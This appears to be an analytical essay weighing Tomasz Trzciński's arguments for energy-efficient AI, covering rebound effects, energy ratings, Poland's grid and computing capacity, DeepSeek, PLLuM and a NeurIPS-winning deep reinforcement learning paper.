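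A start-up that rents processors by the hour saves money when its programs finish sooner, so running time matters more to it than FLOPs. D2DMoE cut running time by 30% at best. Most of the cost in Strubell's example came from the number of training runs, which zero-waste methods do little to reduce. Renting processors for a single run would have cost only $52 to $175.

Trzciński's claim about viability is plausible for a company that runs its own models for many customers. It is weaker for a company that pays a large developer for each query, because it can't add early exits to someone else's model and can only choose a cheaper one. He didn't give an example or a figure in the interview, so it's hard to say how many start-ups he had in mind.

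### The rebound effect

The main objection to the environmental argument is that people use more of something when it becomes cheaper. If a method cuts the energy per query by 60%, the saving is gone once people run 2.5 times as many queries. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, argue that this could easily happen with AI. They compare it to coal in the 19th century, when the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that coal consumption rose as its use became more efficient.

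The effect requires demand to be elastic, meaning that it responds to price, as *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) points out. Suppose the price of a query falls by as much as its energy use, and let $\varepsilon$ be the elasticity of demand, which we can treat as constant. Then total energy use changes by a factor of

$$0.4 \times 2.5^{\varepsilon} = 0.4^{\,1-\varepsilon}.$$

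If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, use grows by a factor of about 1.6 and total energy falls by 37%. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the rebound exactly cancels the saving. If $\varepsilon$ is 1.5, use almost quadruples and total energy rises by 58%.

There is little evidence on which of these is realistic. A review, *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), describes the research on these systemic effects as limited and mostly conceptual. Luccioni and colleagues note that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million graphics processors in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though the chips had become more efficient. Similarly, according to the IEA, energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but AI data centres use more electricity than ever. These figures are consistent with a rebound but don't prove one, because models also became much more capable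 over the same period. Demand would therefore have grown anyway, and nobody knows by how much.

Defenders of efficiency can point to the 2010s. Patterson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing capacity of data centres grew by 550% after 2010 while their energy use rose by only 6%, which means energy per unit of capacity fell by 84%. Luccioni and colleagues accept that alarms raised during the dot-com boom were wrong, partly because forecasters underestimated gains in efficiency, but they don't think AI will necessarily follow the same path.

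A 2022 paper predicted in its title that *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. The 2025 electricity figures don't look like a plateau, although they include inference and measure energy rather than carbon. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) argues that reusing and adapting existing models may reduce the need for large training runs, but total consumption can still rise as companies build cheaper AI into more products.

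Even so, efficiency may keep consumption well below what it would otherwise be. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a service with a billion queries a day uses 0.7 gigawatt-hours daily. If a tenth of the queries became long ones, this would rise to 1.7, but feasible efficiency improvements would reduce it to 0.8.

The objection is also weaker for much of what Trzciński's group works on. Cheaper analysis won't bring many more patients to a hospital that already analyses every retinal scan once, so most of the saving should last. With chatbots and video generators, people can always ask for more. The environmental argument is therefore fairly good for vision systems with a fixed workload, and much less certain for AI as a whole. The financial argument doesn't have this problem, because a start-up that can serve 2.5 times as many customers for the same bill is better off even if it saves no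 energy.

### Efficiency ratings

Something close to Trzciński's washing-machine label already exists. The AI Energy Score, which the AI company Hugging Face and its partners launched in 2025, rates models from one to five stars for their energy use on a common task, such as generating text or classifying images. Participation is voluntary. The commitments of the countries and 37 AI companies that formed a coalition at the Paris AI summit to develop standards for measuring energy are also voluntary, according to Tech Policy Press' *Jevons Paradox Makes Regulating AI Sustainability Imperative*. The EU's AI Act requires most developers of new general-purpose models to document their known or estimated energy consumption, but they have to give this information to regulators on request, not to customers.

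A useful rating would need a standard way of measuring energy use. Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt falls to 0.10 Wh with a narrower method that leaves out some supporting equipment. Two companies could therefore publish very different figures for equally efficient models.

It is also hard to decide how much accuracy should count. A washing machine has one job, and buyers can assume that any new machine will get the clothes clean. A model can save energy by giving worse answers. Trinci and colleagues combine accuracy $A$, in per cent, and energy $E$, in kilowatt-hours, into a single score:

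$$\Omega = 20 \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{A^{2}}{E^{0.125}}\right).$$

With these exponents, halving the energy improves the score as much as raising accuracy from 80% to about 83.5%. On ImageNet-R, another image collection, SimpleCIL scored 76.5 with 61% accuracy, while joint training scored 76.1 with 85% accuracy. Many users would still prefer the jointly trained model, especially in medicine.

The group's own methods would be particularly hard to rate. The energy use of a network with early exits depends on how difficult the images are and on the confidence threshold the user chooses, so a fair label would have to show energy and accuracy at several settings.

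## Does efficiency give a smaller research ecosystem such as Poland's an advantage?

Trzciński made his case for Poland in the same 2024 interview with Science|Business in which he asked for efficiency ratings. The argument is scattered across the article, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Poland makes over 70% of its electricity from fossil fuels, so wasted computation does more harm there than in most of Europe.
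2. Europe has less money and hardware than the US and China, so it must use its resources well to compete.
3. Researchers who deliberately limit energy use find more creative solutions.
4. Efficiency is therefore a field in which a Polish group can lead.

Only part of this argument is in Trzciński's own words. He called energy efficiency "a part of our national story in Poland". The journalist supplied the 70% figure as background and paraphrased his remarks about competition and creativity. The argument also needs comparisons with other countries' harm and resources, which are inferences. The article comes closest to the conclusion when it reports his view that ELLIS Unit Warsaw is uniquely placed to lead work on sustainable AI. He didn't make the much stronger claim that efficiency would let Poland catch up with the US.

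### Poland's electricity

The fossil share has fallen slightly since the interview. Forum Energii's *2025_wrapped* (2026) puts coal at 52.7% of Polish generation in 2025, down from 72.5% in 2021, and its figures imply about 14% for gas. Coal and gas together therefore supply about two thirds of Poland's electricity. LowCarbonPower's *Electricity in Poland in 2025/2026* gives the same share for the year to October 2026. Coal's share is still the highest in the European Union, according to Notes from Poland (2026).

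Each kilowatt-hour of electricity used in Poland causes about 519 grams of emissions, by LowCarbonPower's estimate. In the Florence experiments, RanPAC used 5.68 kWh less than joint training on CIFAR-100. That saving would avoid 2.9 kg of emissions in Poland, but only 0.3 kg on a grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour. Efficiency therefore avoids more emissions in Poland than on a cleaner grid, provided the computing happens there. If a Warsaw company rents processors abroad, the emissions depend on the other country's grid. Poland's high grid emissions also give its researchers a reason to study efficiency, but don't make them better at it.

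Polish developers could also cut emissions by choosing when to compute. Forum Energii reports that almost 1.4 TWh of renewable electricity went unused in 2025 because the power system couldn't absorb it, twice as much as in 2024. That would power Oviedo and colleagues' chatbot service, with a billion queries a day, for more than five years. The largest losses came around midday in summer. Developers can often delay training runs until sunny afternoons, though they can't do the same with chatbot queries, which need immediate answers.

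The argument based on electricity may also stop applying. Notes from Poland describes a draft government plan under which coal would supply less than 5% of electricity by 2040.

### Who gains from efficient methods?

Suppose a Polish laboratory has 1,000 processors, an American company has 100,000, and a new method halves the computation that both need. The laboratory can now do work that used to take 2,000 processors, and the company can do work that used to take 200,000, so the company's capacity is still 100 times the laboratory's. Trzciński's group publishes its methods, so the company can use them too, and it has far more computation to save.

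The laboratory does gain if it wants to do something specific rather than outperform its competitors. It can now run a project that was out of reach when it required 1,500 processors. Efficiency can therefore widen the range of research a small country can do without improving its position relative to larger ones.

Cheaper computation could matter a lot for Polish companies. In 2025 only 8.36% of those with more than ten employees used AI, compared with 19.95% across the EU, according to Eurostat figures in Poland Insight's *AI Development in Poland Depends on Computing Infrastructure*. High cost was among companies' most common reasons for not using it, but they also named a lack of skills and doubts about the benefits, which cheaper computation wouldn't fix.

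### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek is a test of the idea that limits make researchers more creative, because US export controls restricted its access to the best Nvidia chips. In January 2025 it released R1, a free language model that it described as far cheaper than competing models.

In Polskie Radio's *Chinese AI model DeepSeek challenges industry with lower costs, open-source approach* (2025), Trzciński attributed the lower costs to "reduced numerical precision and efficient memory management", among other innovations. He warned that the published costs covered only the final phase of training and left out earlier experiments, but he still thought the savings were significant. He also found it plausible that DeepSeek had trained its model on ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI alleged, though he said this would be hard to prove.

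Bruegel's policy brief *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (2025), published a few weeks later, supports his caution. The low figure for R1 covered only fine-tuning, the last stage of training, and excluded the cost of the underlying model. Bruegel also cites Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, who estimated that DeepSeek had cut training costs eightfold but was behind the best models by a factor of two. That left a net gain of about fourfold, roughly the normal pace of progress at the time. Amodei had an interest in playing down a competitor, but even he accepted that the shortage of chips had pushed DeepSeek to use existing techniques more efficiently.

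DeepSeek is decent evidence that scarcity can encourage good engineering. But the company was hardly poor. The investment fund behind it spent $174 million on two supercomputers, according to Sylwia Czubkowska, a technology journalist quoted by Polskie Radio. One success is also weak evidence of how often scarcity helps, because laboratories that ran out of computing power and gave up don't get news coverage.

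DeepSeek also depended on other companies' spending. According to Bruegel, it fine-tuned R1 on 800,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama, an earlier DeepSeek model and probably OpenAI's o1. This technique, called distillation, is cheap for the new model's developer because other companies have already paid to train the older models. Bruegel recommends that the EU support small models built on top of large ones. That seems sensible, but a country that relies on this approach will usually lag behind the developers of the large models.

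### Polish language models

Poland already has a project of this kind outside Trzciński's group: PLLuM, a family of Polish language models whose developers adapt existing Llama and Mistral models instead of starting from scratch. Marek Kozłowski, who leads the project at the National Information Processing Institute, explained the approach in The Cognitive Revolution's *Sovereign AI in Poland*. He said Polish makes up about 1% or less of the training text of some large models, so these models write understandable Polish that doesn't always sound native. For example, they may open an email with a literal translation of "I hope you stay in good health", which Poles don't normally write.

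PLLuM's developers add Polish text, then examples of tasks, then human judgements about which answers are better. Like MagMax, PLLuM reuses knowledge from earlier training. Kozłowski wants the models to match others ten times their size on Polish language and culture. A small country can reach a specific goal like this without matching the largest companies, since those companies have less reason to work on Polish emails.

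However, reuse requires permission, and Kozłowski said that the licences of several open models forbid their use in the EU. He also worried that more models might become closed. He therefore wants Polish engineers to be able to build their own models, even if these are somewhat worse. Building a model would take much more computing power than adapting Llama.

### Poland's computing power

Piotr Sankowski, who directs the IDEAS Research Institute, where Trzciński now works, puts more weight on hardware than Trzciński does. He told Poland Insight that investment in computing capacity is "a key element", because AI systems are starting to do real work and need the computing power to do it. He also said Poland would struggle to compete in large reasoning models and should find its own specialisations, so he isn't arguing for a race with the US. He compared AI to electricity, for which somebody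 had to invent the hair dryer. Efficient computer vision could be one of those specialisations, which would make his view compatible with Trzciński's, and the two differ mainly in what they would fund first.

Poland's main new project is the Gaia AI Factory in Kraków. It has a budget of €70 million, half from Poland and half from the EU, and will have over a thousand graphics processors, according to ICM's *Poland Launches Gaia AI Factory*. It should be several times as powerful as Helios, the country's fastest computer when the project was announced. DeepSeek's backers spent more than twice Gaia's budget on their two machines.

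The government also wants a "gigafactory", a much larger centre for training advanced models. An earlier plan was for about 30,000 processors costing roughly 5 billion zlotys, according to Poland Insight's *Poland’s planned AI gigafactories could strengthen Europe’s digital sovereignty*. By July 2026 the cost had risen to over 10 billion zlotys, or about €2.3 billion, according to Trojmiasto.pl's *Gigafabryka AI za ponad 10 mld zł. Trójmiasto ma kompetencje* (2026). That month a government committee backed the bid with €100 million, as Interia Biznes' *Polska zawalczy o gigafabrykę AI* reported. This is about 4% of the cost. Poland is bidding with Lithuania, according to Lrytas' *Lietuva ir Lenkija kartu kuria Europos dirbtinio intelekto gigagamyklą* (2026).

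On July 30, 2026, the EU opened a competition to build AI gigafactories, which would still use American chips. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports that the competition is for up to seven sites and €30 billion of investment, of which only about €1 billion is committed.

Even the full €30 billion is small by American standards. In January 2025 OpenAI and Oracle announced a single project, Stargate, worth $100 billion to $500 billion. The US has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Poland Insight. No plausible gain in efficiency would close a gap of this size, especially since the Americans can use the same methods. But Polish researchers need enough hardware to develop and test their ideas, and a machine like Gaia could go a long way towards providing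 it.

### A prize for deeper networks

Trzciński's most prominent recent paper, *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), is about making networks larger. NeurIPS (2025) gave it one of four best paper awards. Networks for reinforcement learning usually have two to five layers, because adding more has tended to make training unstable. Wang and colleagues trained networks with up to 1,024 layers.

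They worked with simulated robots that had to reach a goal, such as a place in a maze, without demonstrations or hand-designed rewards. One network, the critic, looks at an action from a recorded attempt and at several possible goals, and learns to pick the one the robot actually reached later. If $f$ is its score for an action $a$ in situation $s$ and a goal $g$, and $g_i$ is the right goal, training reduces

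$$-\log \frac{e^{f(s,a,g_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(s,a,g_j)}}.$$

With three goals, a score of 2 for the right one and 0 for the others gives a loss of 0.24. If a wrong goal gets the 2 instead, the loss is 2.24. Failed attempts are useful too, because the robot always ends up somewhere. A second network, the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly for the desired goal.

The table shows how many of 1,000 time steps the robot spent near its goal, and how long training took.

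| Task | Steps near goal, 4 layers | Steps near goal, 64 layers | Training, 4 layers | Training, 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 | 10.0 hours | 19.5 hours |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 | 2.1 hours | 11.7 hours |
| Humanoid | 13 | 649 | 1.5 hours | 11.0 hours |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 3 | 159 | 8.7 hours | 46.7 hours |

With 256 layers, the humanoid robot learned to vault over the maze wall. In separate timings for that maze, training took 3.2 hours with four layers and 134 hours with 1,024.

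This conflicts with efficiency if efficiency means using less computation in total, but not if it means getting more from each unit of computation. Deepening a network also adds fewer parameters than widening it by the same factor, because the number of parameters grows in proportion to depth but with the square of width. A network with 4 layers of 2,048 units has about 35 million parameters, while one with 32 layers of 256 units has about 2 million. In three test tasks, going from four layers to eight helped more than making the layers much wider.

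The energy claim has weaker support. According to Science in Poland's *Leap in AI development. Polish researchers break impasse in reinforcement learning*, the researchers say deeper models don't use more energy per output, but their paper contains no energy measurements. A 64-layer network needs about 16 times as much computation per action as a four-layer one. In the Humanoid task, the robot spent 52 times as long near its goal with the deeper network, so computation per successful step fell by about two thirds. In Arm Push Easy, it rose more than sixfold. The claim may therefore be true for hard tasks, but probably not for easy ones.

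Wang and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single graphics processor, according to the project's website. They used JaxGCRL, fast simulation software that Michał Bortkiewicz, a doctoral student in Warsaw, had developed with others. The slides for Bortkiewicz and Pałucki's *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* promote it as a way to do "meaningful RL research on a single GPU". The NeurIPS committee said that another winning paper, on language models, was possible only with industrial-scale computing.

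This is probably the best evidence for Trzciński's view that a small ecosystem can do excellent work with limited means. He drew a similar lesson, telling Science in Poland that researchers can ask good questions "even in Poland", where he considers science funding insufficient. But efficient software helped more here than a deliberate limit on energy did. Wang and colleagues lacked the computing power to go beyond 1,024 layers or to repeat some experiments more than three times. Three of the five authors were at Princeton, and the acknowledgements include the staff of its computing centre, so the paper is also evidence for the value of foreign partners.

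### The upheaval at IDEAS NCBR

Money for hardware doesn't help much if the researchers leave. Sankowski had initiated IDEAS NCBR and was its first head, but on September 25, 2024 the supervisory board chose Grzegorz Borowik, a specialist in AI for cybersecurity, over him. Borowik was due to start on October 1. Many employees resigned, according to TVP World's *Poland to form new AI institute after outcry*. The science ministry defended the selection as competitive and transparent, and a deputy minister pointed to the centre's 2023 loss of 28 million zlotys (€6.5 million). Critics answered that the lack of profit was unsurprising because the centre existed for long-term research.

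The government then promised Sankowski a new institute, with support from three ministries, and hoped to have it running by January 2025. This became the IDEAS Research Institute. Under its *Merger Plan* (September 2025), the old company, IDEAS NCBR, would merge into AKCES NCBR, another company owned by the National Centre for Research and Development. AKCES NCBR took over all of IDEAS NCBR's assets and obligations that December.

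ELLIS Unit Warsaw survived the change. In February 2025, when the unit had 13 researchers, ELLIS listed IDEAS NCBR as the unit's host. ELLIS now lists the IDEAS Research Institute as the main host, with the University of Warsaw and Warsaw University of Technology as co-hosts since December 2025. Having three hosts should make the unit less vulnerable to a dispute at any one of them.

The unit also depends on separate grants from Poland's National Science Centre, the EU and NATO, which helped spread the risk. Trzciński told Science|Business that Poland has an advantage in applying for them because it is a "Widening" country, which the EU wants to involve more in its research programmes. But each grant pays for a particular project, so it can't replace steady funding for a whole team.

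It's hard to tell how much research the dispute prevented. Trzciński's group kept publishing and the NeurIPS award came a year later, but much of that work depended on collaborations and grants outside IDEAS NCBR. Stable funding would be cheap compared with hardware. The 2023 loss that the deputy minister complained about was less than a tenth of Gaia's budget.
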